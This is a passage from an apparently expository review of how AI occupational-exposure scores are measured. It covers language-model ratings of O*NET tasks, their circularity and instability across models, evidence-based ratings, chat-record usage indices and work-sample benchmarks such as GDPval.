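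The AIOE and the 2023 ratings agree closely, but they are not independent sources. Although online respondents judged abilities for the AIOE and a language model judged tasks for the 2023 ratings, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) points out that both are based on O\*NET.

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, goes further and argues that the AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings largely re-label how cognitive a job is. Across 773 occupations, the AIOE has a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.91 with an index of manual ability. For the GPT-4 ratings, the figures are 0.70 and −0.83. The two scores have a correlation of 0.86 with each other. Webb's patent score is almost unrelated to either and only weakly related to cognitive content, at 0.13. A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation across the ten areas of AI behind the AIOE, so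 the areas are nearly interchangeable. Occupations with higher AIOE or GPT-4 scores tend to pay more, but that relationship reverses once Rai controls for cognitive content.

The correlations alone don't show that the scores are wrong, because language models work with text and any good measure of exposure to them ought to be higher for cognitive work. A more important question is whether the scores can distinguish one kind of desk work from another. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares the 2023 beta scores with new ones from three 2026 models, which all rated the same tasks under a single new rubric. Across all tasks, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92. Among tasks that each new model judged not to be physical, it fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. Some of that drop is expected, because removing the physical tasks narrows the range of scores, and the remaining tasks differed from model to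 model. Even so, much of the agreement across all tasks seems to come from both sets of ratings placing desk work above manual work.

If that is mostly what raters can do reliably, a forecaster can be fairly confident about which occupations are more exposed than others, but less confident about the exposed share of wages. That share also depends on how generously raters score desk work overall. The average score from the same seven models fell from 0.47 to 0.31 when the instructions and background material changed.

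## Language models as raters of their own abilities

The 2023 ratings exist in two versions, one by people and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues treat the human version as their main result, but most later studies use the GPT-4 scores, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. Forecasts that use those scores therefore depend on one language model's ratings of what language models can do.

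### How GPT-4 rated the tasks

The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had already reviewed answers from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI. The researchers labelled the activities that clearly needed strength or dexterity, and the annotators labelled most of the rest. The annotators knew the models well but knew less about the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators came from a narrow range of occupations. The annotators also mostly saw a general activity without the occupation it belonged to.

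An early version of GPT-4 then applied a similar rubric to every pair of task and occupation. The researchers had first adjusted the rubric's wording so that GPT-4's labels would agree better with a sample they had labelled themselves. They deliberately kept the human and GPT-4 rubrics slightly different, to steer the model towards reasonable labels without influencing the human raters too much. GPT-4's labels changed with the wording and order of the prompt, the examples and the definitions, and the researchers conclude that neither the human nor the GPT-4 ratings are the ground truth.

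The rubric describes the chatbots of early 2023, which were weaker than GPT-4. "Self-rating" here therefore means that GPT-4 judged a description of other language models from the same company.

The researchers measured how often the two sets of labels matched. They also gave GPT-4 a second version of the rubric to see how consistent its labels were across the two versions.

| Comparison | Score | Agreement | Correlation |
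|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and humans | Alpha (E1 only) | 80.8% | 0.223 |
| GPT-4 and humans | Beta (E1 plus half of E2) | 65.6% | 0.591 |
| GPT-4 and humans | Zeta (E1 plus E2) | 82.1% | 0.654 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 with a second rubric | Alpha | 91.1% | 0.611 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 with a second rubric | Beta | 76.0% | 0.705 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 with a second rubric | Zeta | 82.4% | 0.680 |

GPT-4 and the humans agreed about direct exposure on 81% of tasks, yet the correlation between their labels was only 0.22. Most tasks are not directly exposed, so two raters who label most tasks "not exposed" will usually agree even if their labels are only weakly correlated.

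For every 1,000 tasks, the humans put about 150 in E1, meaning that a chatbot alone could halve the time they take, and GPT-4 put about 140 there. Their agreement rate of 80.8%, or 808 tasks, implies that both chose E1 for only about 49 tasks and neither chose it for the other 759. So the humans agreed with only about a third of GPT-4's E1 labels. Labelling every task "not directly exposed" would have matched the humans 85% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

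The 82.1% agreement on zeta is much better evidence, because about half of all tasks count as exposed on that score and random labelling would produce agreement of only about 50%.

Human raters and GPT-4 agree on the alpha score's total, at 14% or 15% of tasks, but mostly disagree about which tasks those are. The total would still hold in a forecast that weights tasks by wages if the disagreements were spread evenly over well-paid and badly paid work, but that can't be assumed. GPT-4 also disagreed with itself when given a second rubric. If that rubric produced about as many E1 (directly exposed) labels as the first, roughly a third of the tasks that GPT-4 had originally labeled E1 lost that label.

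Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements closely, but they noticed three kinds of task that raters found hard to score. Some tasks, such as meetings, would change only if several people changed their habits. Others, such as counselling, involve a rule or norm that calls for human judgement. For others, such as making reservations, older software already does the job. In each case, the rater has to decide what "could halve the time" means before deciding whether it is true.

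### The circularity charge

The most common objection to these ratings is that they are circular. In an article on research by its economist Michelle Yin, Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes her and her co-authors saying that the technology under study "serves as the instrument that measures its own reach". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A language model that rates a task answers from the text it learned in training. It has not watched anyone do the work, and it does not try the task.
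2. That text includes many claims about what AI can do, including earlier studies of exposure.
3. The company that made the model gains if people believe that AI is widely useful.
4. Nothing outside the model checks the label before a forecaster uses it.

If all four hold, a high score may reflect what people write about AI and not what AI does.

The 2023 procedure fits the first premise, because GPT-4 got a rubric and a one-line task but no evidence about the work or the technology. The second premise is very likely true but hard to prove. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, think that training text probably contains the academic and policy debate that defined exposure in the first place. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing rubric ratings with scores based on simulated tasks. At the highest level of exposure,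 the importance of various basic skills in an occupation explains 53% of the variation in the rubric ratings but only 8.5% of the variation in the simulation scores. Programming is the skill that matters most for the rubric ratings, so a model asked for its opinion may rely on the idea that AI is good at programming jobs. But noise in the simulation scores would also produce a low figure, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

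The weakest premise is that companies' commercial interests drive the ratings. If they did, models from the same company should give similar ratings. Henseke and colleagues had nine models from three companies rate 1,100 combinations of a work activity and an occupational group from the British survey they had used before. Of the variation due to the rater rather than the work, 11% was associated with the company, 17% with the model version within a company, and 72% with a particular model's rating of a particular item. This doesn't rule out an optimism that all AI companies share, which would raise every rating alike. But in 2023, human raters tended to give the most exposed occupations higher scores than GPT-4 did.

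The argument doesn't need the commercial premise, because a model with no commercial bias would still repeat the errors in its training text. The argument depends mostly on the lack of an outside check, since a reliable check would expose mistakes whatever their cause.

### Bias, instability and tuning

People often raise the circularity charge and then cite disagreement between models as proof. These are separate problems, and Henseke and colleagues give a formula that makes the difference clear:

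rating = true exposure + error shared by all models + error specific to this model + noise in this one rating

*Self-rating bias* is an error that language models share when they rate AI's abilities. If every model overrates AI at negotiating, for example, their ratings will agree but be wrong, so comparing them can't reveal the error.

*Instability* is the error specific to a model plus the noise. Researchers can detect it by swapping one model for another and reduce it by averaging over several models.

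Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its ratings closer to their own labels, and they also supplied some of the human labels. The agreement between GPT-4 and the humans is therefore partly a result of how the researchers set up the comparison, which makes it weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters would be. Later studies that reuse the rubric also reuse its worked examples, so the researchers' views can influence other models' ratings even without further tuning.

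Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Adjusting prompts until several models agree would make their ratings more stable, but it would also move those ratings towards the judgement of whoever adjusts the prompts.

### Three models, one rubric

The best-known evidence of instability is the 3.6-fold gap in average exposure that Yin and colleagues report in their working paper among ratings by GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. One pair of models gave the same label to only 57% of tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports that the pair that agreed most often did so on 73%.

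Ratings for individual occupations varied widely between models. GPT-4 had rated economists as 10% exposed, while GPT-5 rated them at just over 50% and Claude 4.5 at 80%, according to the Financial Times. Claude gave high scores to jobs that consist of managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. This gap seems to reflect different interpretations of what counts as speeding up management more than different estimates of what chatbots can do.

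Summaries of the paper disagree about its ranges. Yin's own opinion piece for IZA World of Labor gives 14% to 51% as the share of *occupations* with high direct exposure. Northwestern University gives that range as the share of the average job's *tasks* that AI could affect, and 3% to 51% as the share of occupations at high risk. Northwestern's version is almost certainly right, because the paper's abstract describes the 3.6-fold gap as a gap in mean exposure, and 51 divided by 14 is 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* also reports mean exposure of 0.14 to 0.51. So the range for highly exposed occupations is 3% to 51%, a factor of 17. It is wider because counting only the occupations above a cut-off turns moderate differences in scores into large differences in counts.

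Newer models may give higher scores because they have read about newer AI, a possibility the Financial Times columnists raise. GPT-5's average, about twice GPT-4's, is consistent with this. But newer knowledge does not easily explain most of the 3.6-fold gap, which lies between Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, models of roughly the same generation. The rubric also describes a system from early 2023, so a rater who followed it exactly would give much the same answer in any year. A higher score may therefore mean that the model did not follow all of its instructions. Yin and her co-authors warn that re-running an old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores.

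Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate how exposure relates to jobs, with a difference-in-differences design that compares how outcomes changed over time for more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. For counties, the estimate ranged across models from significantly negative to positive but not significant.

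Later accounts overstate the county result. The Financial Times describes the second estimate as a weak positive impact, and the IZA piece says that exposure predicted employment gains, but the estimate is statistically insignificant and supports neither claim. The choice of ratings still matters, because a researcher using one set would have reported job losses and a researcher using the other would have reported no clear effect.

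### How a rater's error changes an estimate

Textbook measurement error is random noise around the truth, and it pulls an estimated effect towards zero. Errors in model ratings are of a different kind, because a model can also stretch or compress the real differences between jobs. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, derive a formula for scores based on chat records, and the same algebra works for ratings:

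estimated effect = true effect × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ (lambda) is how much the score changes when true exposure changes by one unit, and κ (kappa) is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the noise. Ordinary measurement error is the case where λ is 1.

Suppose full exposure really lowers employment by 10%, and κ is 4.

| Rater | λ | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses differences by half | 0.5 | −10.0% |
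| Neither stretches nor compresses | 1 | −8.0% |
| Doubles differences | 2 | −4.7% |

The reality is the same in each row, and the estimates differ by a factor of about two. (The top row is right only by luck, because the compression happens to offset the noise exactly.)

With a positive λ, this formula cannot turn a loss into a gain. The sign can change only if the errors are correlated with some other cause of employment growth. For instance, if a model overrates supervisors' exposure, and supervisors' jobs are growing for reasons unrelated to AI, the overrating makes exposure appear to increase employment. More data would not help, because the error does not average out.

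A GDP forecast contains no such regression. The forecaster multiplies the exposed share of wages by the other inputs, so an error in that share changes the forecast proportionally. Suppose, as in the example of the clerks and builders, that people use AI in half of the exposed work, it saves 30%, and the labour share is 0.6. If the exposed share of wages equals the exposed share of tasks, an exposed share of 14% gives a TFP gain of 1.3%, and a share of 51% gives 4.6%.

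### Do occupations and rankings hold up?

Defenders of the scores point out that raters agree more about occupations than about tasks. After averaging the beta scores within each occupation, Eloundou and colleagues found that humans and GPT-4 agreed closely. This is expected because an occupation has about 20 tasks, so a rater's random mistakes partly cancel in the average.

Much of the agreement with human raters comes from the easy distinction between desk work and manual work. Across occupations, the new scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* have a correlation of 0.85 with the human beta ratings of 2023. Among tasks that a computer could in principle handle, the correlation is −0.10. The two studies measure somewhat different things, so their scores shouldn't be expected to match perfectly, but on these tasks they don't agree at all.

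Another defence is that models may put jobs in the same order even if they disagree about how exposed those jobs are. *Nine Raters, One Index* supports this. The rank correlations between pairs of its nine models run from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81, although the share of British jobs that score above 0.5 ranges from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. Henseke and colleagues used a slightly easier threshold than the 2023 rubric, a 25% time saving, and let each model assign probabilities to the four classes. Raising the threshold to 50% cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but barely changed the order.

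This seems to contradict Yin, whom Northwestern University quotes as saying that the models' rankings of the jobs most at risk "barely correlate". The two findings may differ because they look at different parts of the ranking. In the British data, every model kept the three lowest-ranked occupations in the bottom eight of 78, but media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th. The models also had more chances to disagree in the American study, where they rated thousands of narrow tasks, than in the British one, where they rated broad activities. It seems safe to say that professional work is generally more exposed than manual work, but not to name the ten most exposed jobs.

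Henseke and colleagues respond by using only each job's rank in all their later analysis. That is sensible for a study that compares more and less exposed workers, but a GDP forecaster needs a share of wages and can't multiply a ranking by a labour share.

The 0.1%-to-38% range somewhat overstates the forecaster's uncertainty, because a GDP estimate uses average exposure, and the nine models' averages run only from 0.29 to 0.46. With the same invented inputs as before, those averages give a TFP gain of 2.6% to 4.1%. The highest estimate is 1.6 times the lowest, a much smaller spread than the earlier factor of 3.6, though part of the improvement may come from the different rubric and task list.

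### Panels of several models

Yin and her co-authors recommend that studies based on model ratings report results from several models. *Nine Raters, One Index* shows what using several models can achieve and how to choose them. Henseke and colleagues changed one feature of the rating process at a time and measured how similar the resulting orderings were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| What changes between two ratings | Likeness of the orderings |
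|---|---|
| Random seed only (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Random seed only (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

A model gives similar ratings when asked again, so stable results over five runs of one model are little evidence that other models would agree. Ratings differ as much between versions of Google's models as between models from different companies. A panel with only the latest model from each company would therefore understate the disagreement, and a good panel should include older models too.

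A single model's rating has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of all nine has a reliability of 0.96. Henseke and colleagues note that the second figure accounts only for errors that differ between models. The calculation counts an error that all nine share as reliability, so averaging their ratings does not address the charge of circularity.

They also ran each analysis nine times, once with each set of ratings, to see how the disagreement affected the results. Pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones under all nine sets, though the decline had begun before ChatGPT. The choice of model accounted for about 5% of the uncertainty in the pay result and 92% in the result for job adverts. A paper that used only one model would have reported both findings with similar confidence.

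*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reaches a similar view using a panel of eight models. The models agreed only moderately on the level of exposure and disagreed most about administrative and clerical duties. This is a problem because office work makes up a large part of what forecasters expect AI to speed up. Older models also gave a different overall level of exposure, so the age of the models matters as well as their number.

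### Evidence in place of memory

Giving the model evidence answers the circularity charge more directly. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that policymakers should not accept scores that come only from a model's memory. They collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, and 19,000 research abstracts. They then had three models rate each task, supplying relevant passages and facts about the occupation's working conditions, as in their later index.

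The ratings were far more stable when the models had evidence. The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1. This changed more than 20% of the labels made without evidence, but fewer than 1.6% of those made with it.

Stable labels can still be wrong, so Mouchel and colleagues also asked five people to compare the labels for 200 tasks that the models had labeled differently with and without evidence. The judges saw the labels in random order, without explanations. The majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70% of cases, the other label in 24%, and neither in the rest.

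The test is fair but limited. The judges were the researchers and members of their group. They agreed only moderately, and none of them needed to know the job in question. Language models made the other comparisons, including the check that the ratings relied on the passages, so part of the evidence against self-rating comes from models' judgments of ratings made by models.

In the later index of Mouchel and colleagues, the scores with added context and a calibration step match recorded Claude use slightly better than the 2023 ratings do, with a correlation of 0.686 compared with 0.640. Adding context without the calibration gave 0.662, which is not a statistically significant improvement. The rank correlations for the calibrated scores and the 2023 ratings are almost identical, at 0.702 and 0.701.

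Retrieving evidence only partly answers the objection that language models are rating their own abilities. The model no longer relies only on what it learned in training, and readers can check and dispute the passages behind a label, which they could not do with GPT-4's ratings. But news articles contain many optimistic claims about AI, many of which start as company announcements. Mouchel and colleagues added the facts about working conditions partly to counter this optimism. News coverage is also thin for manual and less fashionable jobs, so for these the model still relies on what it learned in training.

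### A narrower question

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gets much closer agreement by using a more specific rubric. The rubric scores each task by how easily a developer could train AI to do it through reinforcement learning, rather than by how much time AI would save. In reinforcement learning, a model practises and gets a reward for good results.

A language model first assesses whether the task requires a physical body. If it does, the score is zero. Otherwise, the model rates the task from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, such as whether someone can verify the result, whether software can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. The task's score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

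Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 all applied this rubric. Across occupations, Gemini's scores had correlations of 0.971 and 0.965 with those of the other two models. Across individual tasks, the three pairs had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The average scores were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. The highest is only 14% above the lowest, a much smaller difference than the 3.6-fold gap. This suggests that much of the instability comes from the vagueness of "could halve the time".

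Some of the agreement between the models comes from the physical test. In the Gemini ratings, 44% of tasks fail this test and score zero, and the models' results on it matched for about 94% of tasks. Two raters who agree on which tasks require physical work will have well-correlated scores even if they differ on the rest. Still, the averages would probably not be so close if the models applied the eight questions very differently.

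However, the new index measures how easy a task is to train on, rather than how much time AI saves on it. AI may save little time on a task that is easy to train on, and a chatbot may already make a task much quicker even if it is hard to train on. Power plant operators score high on the new index and low on the 2023 ratings, and musicians do the reverse. A score of 60 is not a percentage, so a forecaster cannot use it as the exposed share of wages. The researchers also note that their models may share biases with the GPT-4 ratings, and they say the next step is to compare the index with actual automation.

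## Checking exposure against recorded AI use and benchmarks

The charge of circularity is strong mainly because the ratings lack an outside check. Some researchers have tried to provide one by examining what people already ask chatbots to do, and others by giving AI systems real work tasks and having professionals grade the results.

### How a chat becomes an O\*NET task

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people ask Claude to do. The first, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used Claude to match each of a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans to the O\*NET task that fitted it best. O\*NET has too many tasks to compare with a conversation all at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree, and Claude chose a branch at each level until it reached a single task. A task counted as used if it appeared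 in at least 15 conversations from five different accounts.

By that test, about 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% had some in at least three-quarters. Anthropic (2026) later put the first figure at 49%, but that figure counts every task recorded in any report so far, so it can only rise.

*Working with AI*, Microsoft's study of 200,000 Bing Copilot chats from 2024, matches each chat to every activity that fits instead of only the best one. It uses O\*NET's 332 "intermediate" work activities, which are broader than tasks and shared between occupations. OpenAI's GPT-4o first describes the chat in the style of an O\*NET activity. A program then ranks the 332 activities by similarity to that description, and GPT-4o goes through them twenty at a time, marking whether each one fits the chat.

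GPT-4o does all this twice, once for what the user wants to achieve and once for what the chatbot does. If someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, the user's activity is repairing plumbing and the chatbot's is explaining a procedure. In 40% of the conversations, the two lists of activities do not overlap. A chat can therefore count as use of AI for a plumber's work even if the chatbot does none of that work.

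An occupation's score in the Copilot study is a sum over its activities:

score = sum of (covered or not × completion rate × scope × weight of the activity in the job)

An activity is "covered" if it makes up at least 0.05% of recorded activity. Scope is the share of chats in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Suppose a covered activity has a weight of 20% in a job, Copilot completes it in 80% of chats, and its scope is 50%. It adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 points to the job's score. If the activity made up only 0.04% of recorded activity, it would add nothing. The researchers chose the cut-off so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities covered, and they warn that the size of the scores depends strongly on it. Forecasters can use the scores to rank jobs, but not as shares of wages.

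The matching is only moderately reliable. On a sample of 195 chats, the researchers compared labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between a person and GPT-4o. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but it is not very informative because almost every activity is a "no" for almost every chat. Whether the chatbot completed the user's task is even harder to judge. In a related test, two people reached a kappa of only 0.25 on that question.

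Some studies deliberately match chats to job tasks loosely. The classifier in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) is prompted to keep any task whose core skill overlaps with the chat, and to reject only those with "NO conceivable connection". One example in the prompt matches a chat about an equilibrium constant to the task of calculating amounts of chemicals, so a student's homework can count as AI use in a laboratory job.

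Chat records can also assign generic requests to the wrong occupation. If a nurse asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, the request may count as AI use by editors rather than nurses. Yin and Ogut cite Bick and colleagues, who compared chat records with a survey of workers. In the chat records, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified under the task "Edit written materials or documents", though only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list it. The 5% of tasks with the most AI use account for 57% of use in the chat records and 19% in the survey.

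### What a chat record leaves out

A chat that matches an occupation's task may not come from someone in that occupation. Handa and colleagues point out that many nutrition questions probably come from people who want to eat better, not dietitians, and that a request for a basic omelette recipe doesn't show that the user is working as a cook. By February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer site were personal, up from 35% three months earlier. Researchers can filter out personal chats, but they rely on Claude to classify which chats are for work.

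Chat records also don't show whether the user pasted the answer into a report, rewrote it or ignored it. This makes it harder to distinguish *automated* use, in which someone hands over a task, from *augmentative* use, in which they work on it with the AI. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classed 45% of consumer chats from November 2025 as automated. Some of those users probably edited the result afterwards, which would make the use augmentative.

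Changes to a product can look like changes in the work people use it for. Programmers have been moving from Claude's chat site to Claude Code, which connects through the API, the interface that lets software call the model directly. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls, each with its own task label, so programming that used to be recorded as one kind of work can now be recorded as several.

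Employers have better data on AI users. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matches 17.4 million ChatGPT messages from 1,764 organisations with the senders' job titles, so the researchers don't have to guess a user's job from the messages. But it covers only organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, and it records each person's title at a single date.

### How "observed exposure" works

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine Claude's records with the 2023 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to produce a score they call observed exposure. They designed it to pick out jobs that AI might displace. Mouchel and colleagues write the score for a single task as a product of three terms:

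task score = (at least 100 work-related uses?) × (2023 beta of at least 0.5?) × automation factor

Each of the two questions is scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The automation factor ranges from 0.5 when all use is augmentative to 1 when all use is automated. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long workers spend on each task.

The threshold of 100 uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic in the sample. A task with 101 uses counts as much as one with 100,000. The 2023 rating only determines whether a task is eligible, and E1 and E2 tasks are equally eligible.

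A hypothetical maintenance worker illustrates the gate's effect. One of the worker's tasks is repairing equipment after an inspection, which the 2023 rubric lists as an example of E0. Suppose mechanics nevertheless start describing faults to Claude and following its instructions.

| Task | Share of time | 2023 beta | Work-related uses | Automated share of use | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
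| Write up job notes | 30% | 1 | 4,000 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Order parts | 10% | 0.5 | 60 | 50% | 0 |
| Repair equipment after an inspection | 60% | 0 | 5,000 | 0% | 0 |

The worker's observed exposure is 0.3 × 0.75 = 22.5%. Repairs have the most recorded use but score zero because they are rated E0, and the formula gives every E0 task a zero. They would still score zero with five million uses. Without this rule, repairs would score 0.5 and raise the total to 52.5%. Observed exposure therefore can't show whether the 2023 raters wrongly put a task in E0, since the formula ignores any use recorded for that task.

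The automation factor makes sense for a measure of displacement but is hard to justify in a GDP forecast. A lawyer who drafts a contract with Claude in half the usual time saves as many hours as one who hands half the drafting over to Claude entirely, but the factor gives the first use half as much weight.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that each step involves judgement calls, and report that the ranking of jobs hardly changes when they make those calls differently. That is reassuring about the ranking, but the level of exposure could still be wrong.

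### What the use data can still tell us

The raw usage records, before anyone applies the gate, do contain independent evidence about the ratings. According to Anthropic, tasks with a beta of 1 account for 68% of recorded Claude use, and tasks with a beta of 0 account for 3%. In GPT-4's 2023 ratings, tasks with a beta of 1 make up 13.5% of all tasks, and those with a beta of 0 make up about 45%. The share of use is therefore about five times the share of tasks for directly exposed tasks, and about a fifteenth of it for unexposed tasks. GPT-4's ratings could not have caused this pattern, so they did pick up a real difference between tasks. Much of it is probably the difference between desk work and manual work, since people mostly bring written work to a chatbot.

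A task needs 0.0025% of use to qualify, and this threshold excludes the last 3% of use. That 3% is 1,200 times what one task needs, so if it were spread evenly, it could lift 1,200 more tasks over the threshold. Only 1,288 tasks in the data of Mouchel and colleagues have a positive score now. Use is never spread evenly, so the real number must be far lower, but the 3% figure alone isn't enough to estimate how much lower.

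Among tasks that pass the gate, the 2023 ratings carry much less information about which tasks have recorded use. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the ratings separate tasks with a positive observed score from tasks without one. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen task with recorded use has a higher rating than a randomly chosen task without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 3,391 tasks, the ratings score 0.766, but the gate inflates this figure because it allows a positive observed score only for tasks with a beta of at least 0.5. A rating that only put the E0 tasks at the bottom and guessed about all the others would already score about 0.74. Among the 1,863 tasks that pass the gate, the 2023 ratings score 0.543, barely better than guessing.

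The newer ratings by Mouchel and colleagues score between 0.64 and 0.67 on those 1,863 tasks. Their finer scale gives them some advantage, but they still beat the 2023 ratings after rounding to the same three values. The newer ratings were at a disadvantage on the full set of tasks because the target there includes zeros taken from the 2023 ratings. They have the same disadvantage in the correlations with recorded Claude use.

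Only 7.6% of the matched tasks have a score above zero, and the zeros are hard to interpret. A zero might mean that AI is no help, that firms have been slow to adopt it, that people use another company's product, or that the task is too rare to appear 100 times. For example, the 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies as directly exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed up this task, but they have not seen Claude do it. Mouchel and colleagues tried to distinguish between the zeros by giving less weight to those for tasks that their own models rated as exposed. They acknowledge that this is circular, because it uses exposure ratings to adjust the evidence that should correct them.

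Recorded AI use also does not establish that a task is exposed. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use, the calibrated index of Mouchel and colleagues puts 304 in E0. Most of these include some drafting or record-keeping, but other work takes up most of the time. A physiotherapist may well use Claude to write up notes on a treatment, but this does not halve the time the treatment takes, so the E0 rating and the usage record could both be correct.

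The Copilot study provides a cleaner comparison because it does not use the 2023 ratings as a filter. Across occupations, weighted by employment, its scores have a correlation of 0.73 with those ratings. The scores' correlation with wages is only 0.13, so weighting by wages would probably raise the exposed share less than it does with the 2023 ratings.

### Users are not the workforce

Suppose two occupations each have 10,000 workers, and 5% of each use a chatbot to write up their notes. If the users in the first occupation all use Claude and those in the second all use Copilot, Claude's records will show 500 users in the first and none in the second. A measure based only on Claude's records would make the first occupation look exposed and the second untouched, no matter how many Claude chats it included.

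Claude use is distributed very differently across occupations than employment is. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4% of US workers, but Yin and Ogut report that tasks from those occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

Yin and Ogut ran the same employment regression ten times, changing only the source of the exposure score. The sources were several releases of Claude data, Microsoft's Copilot data and versions of the Massenkoff–McCrory score. The regression tested whether employment changed differently in more exposed occupations after 2022, using census survey data on 13.1 million person-years from 2015 to 2024. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest in magnitude was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated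 with employment 0.12 percentage points lower when the score came from the earliest consumer Claude release, and 0.22 points lower when it came from the latest.

They also rebuilt the Massenkoff–McCrory score separately from Claude's consumer and enterprise channels. In all three releases that had both channels, the consumer version gave negative, statistically significant estimates, and the enterprise version gave positive estimates that were not significant. The finding is therefore better described as a loss in the consumer version and no clear effect in the enterprise version. Since both channels use the same family of models and the same method of matching chats to tasks, the difference most likely comes from who uses each channel and for what.

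Yin and Ogut propose dividing each occupation's score by how over-represented the occupation is on the platform. This correction shrinks the estimated employment loss by 93% for the Massenkoff–McCrory score and by 42% for Copilot. It also weakens the association between the Massenkoff–McCrory score and official job growth projections, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points over a decade.

These reductions probably overstate the effect of selection. Programmers may be over-represented partly because AI helps them more, and the correction removes that effect along with the bias. Yin and Ogut note that applying it to an occupation's plain share of conversations leaves only the occupation's share of employment, which has nothing to do with AI. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations, are at the top of the corrected ranking. Chats are also classified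 by the occupation whose tasks they resemble, not by the user's actual job, so some of what the correction treats as a skewed user base may be a skewed mix of requests. The factor of 1.9 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the correction.

The threshold in the formula given by Mouchel and colleagues should also protect observed exposure from some of this. Once a coding task has passed 100 uses, more use by programmers doesn't affect whether it counts. The threshold still favours occupations with many users, because their rarer tasks reach 100 uses while the common tasks of other occupations may not. Yin and Ogut describe their version as weighting the 2023 ratings by shares of conversations, so the mix of users affects it more directly.

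### Testing AI on samples of real work

Benchmark results don't depend on who uses which chatbot, because researchers choose the work. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The AI system gets the request and files, and other professionals in the occupation compare its product with the original professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's product is at least as good.

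Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score on GDPval in September 2025, at just under 48%. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and it has released stronger models since.

The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as finished work. Lund and colleagues report that AI agents completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index came out in autumn 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since, so that figure is a baseline rather than a current success rate.

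In the same autumn, AI scored near 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects. GDPval uses well-specified office tasks, whereas the freelance projects are often longer and require unusual file formats that must work together. Neither set of tasks is a random sample of paid work, so neither percentage is the share of paid work that AI can do. *Working with AI* makes the same point about benchmarks in general and cites a review that found them skewed towards software development.

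These tests answer part of the circularity charge, because people grade actual output instead of relying on a model's estimate of what it could do. But they measure quality, while exposure depends on time saved. Suppose a report takes an analyst four hours, and a model's draft is good enough 83% of the time. The analyst spends half an hour writing instructions and an hour checking the draft, and writes the report from scratch in the other 17% of cases. The average time is 0.5 + 1 + 0.17 × 4 = 2.2 hours, a saving of 45%, which falls short of the 50% the 2023 rubric requires for a task to count as exposed. If checking took half an hour, the saving would be 58% and the task would be exposed, with the same model and the same benchmark score.

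An AI agent that fails to deliver a whole animated video may still write the script and halve the freelancer's total time. The agent would score zero for that project on the Remote Labor Index, but the project would still count as exposed.

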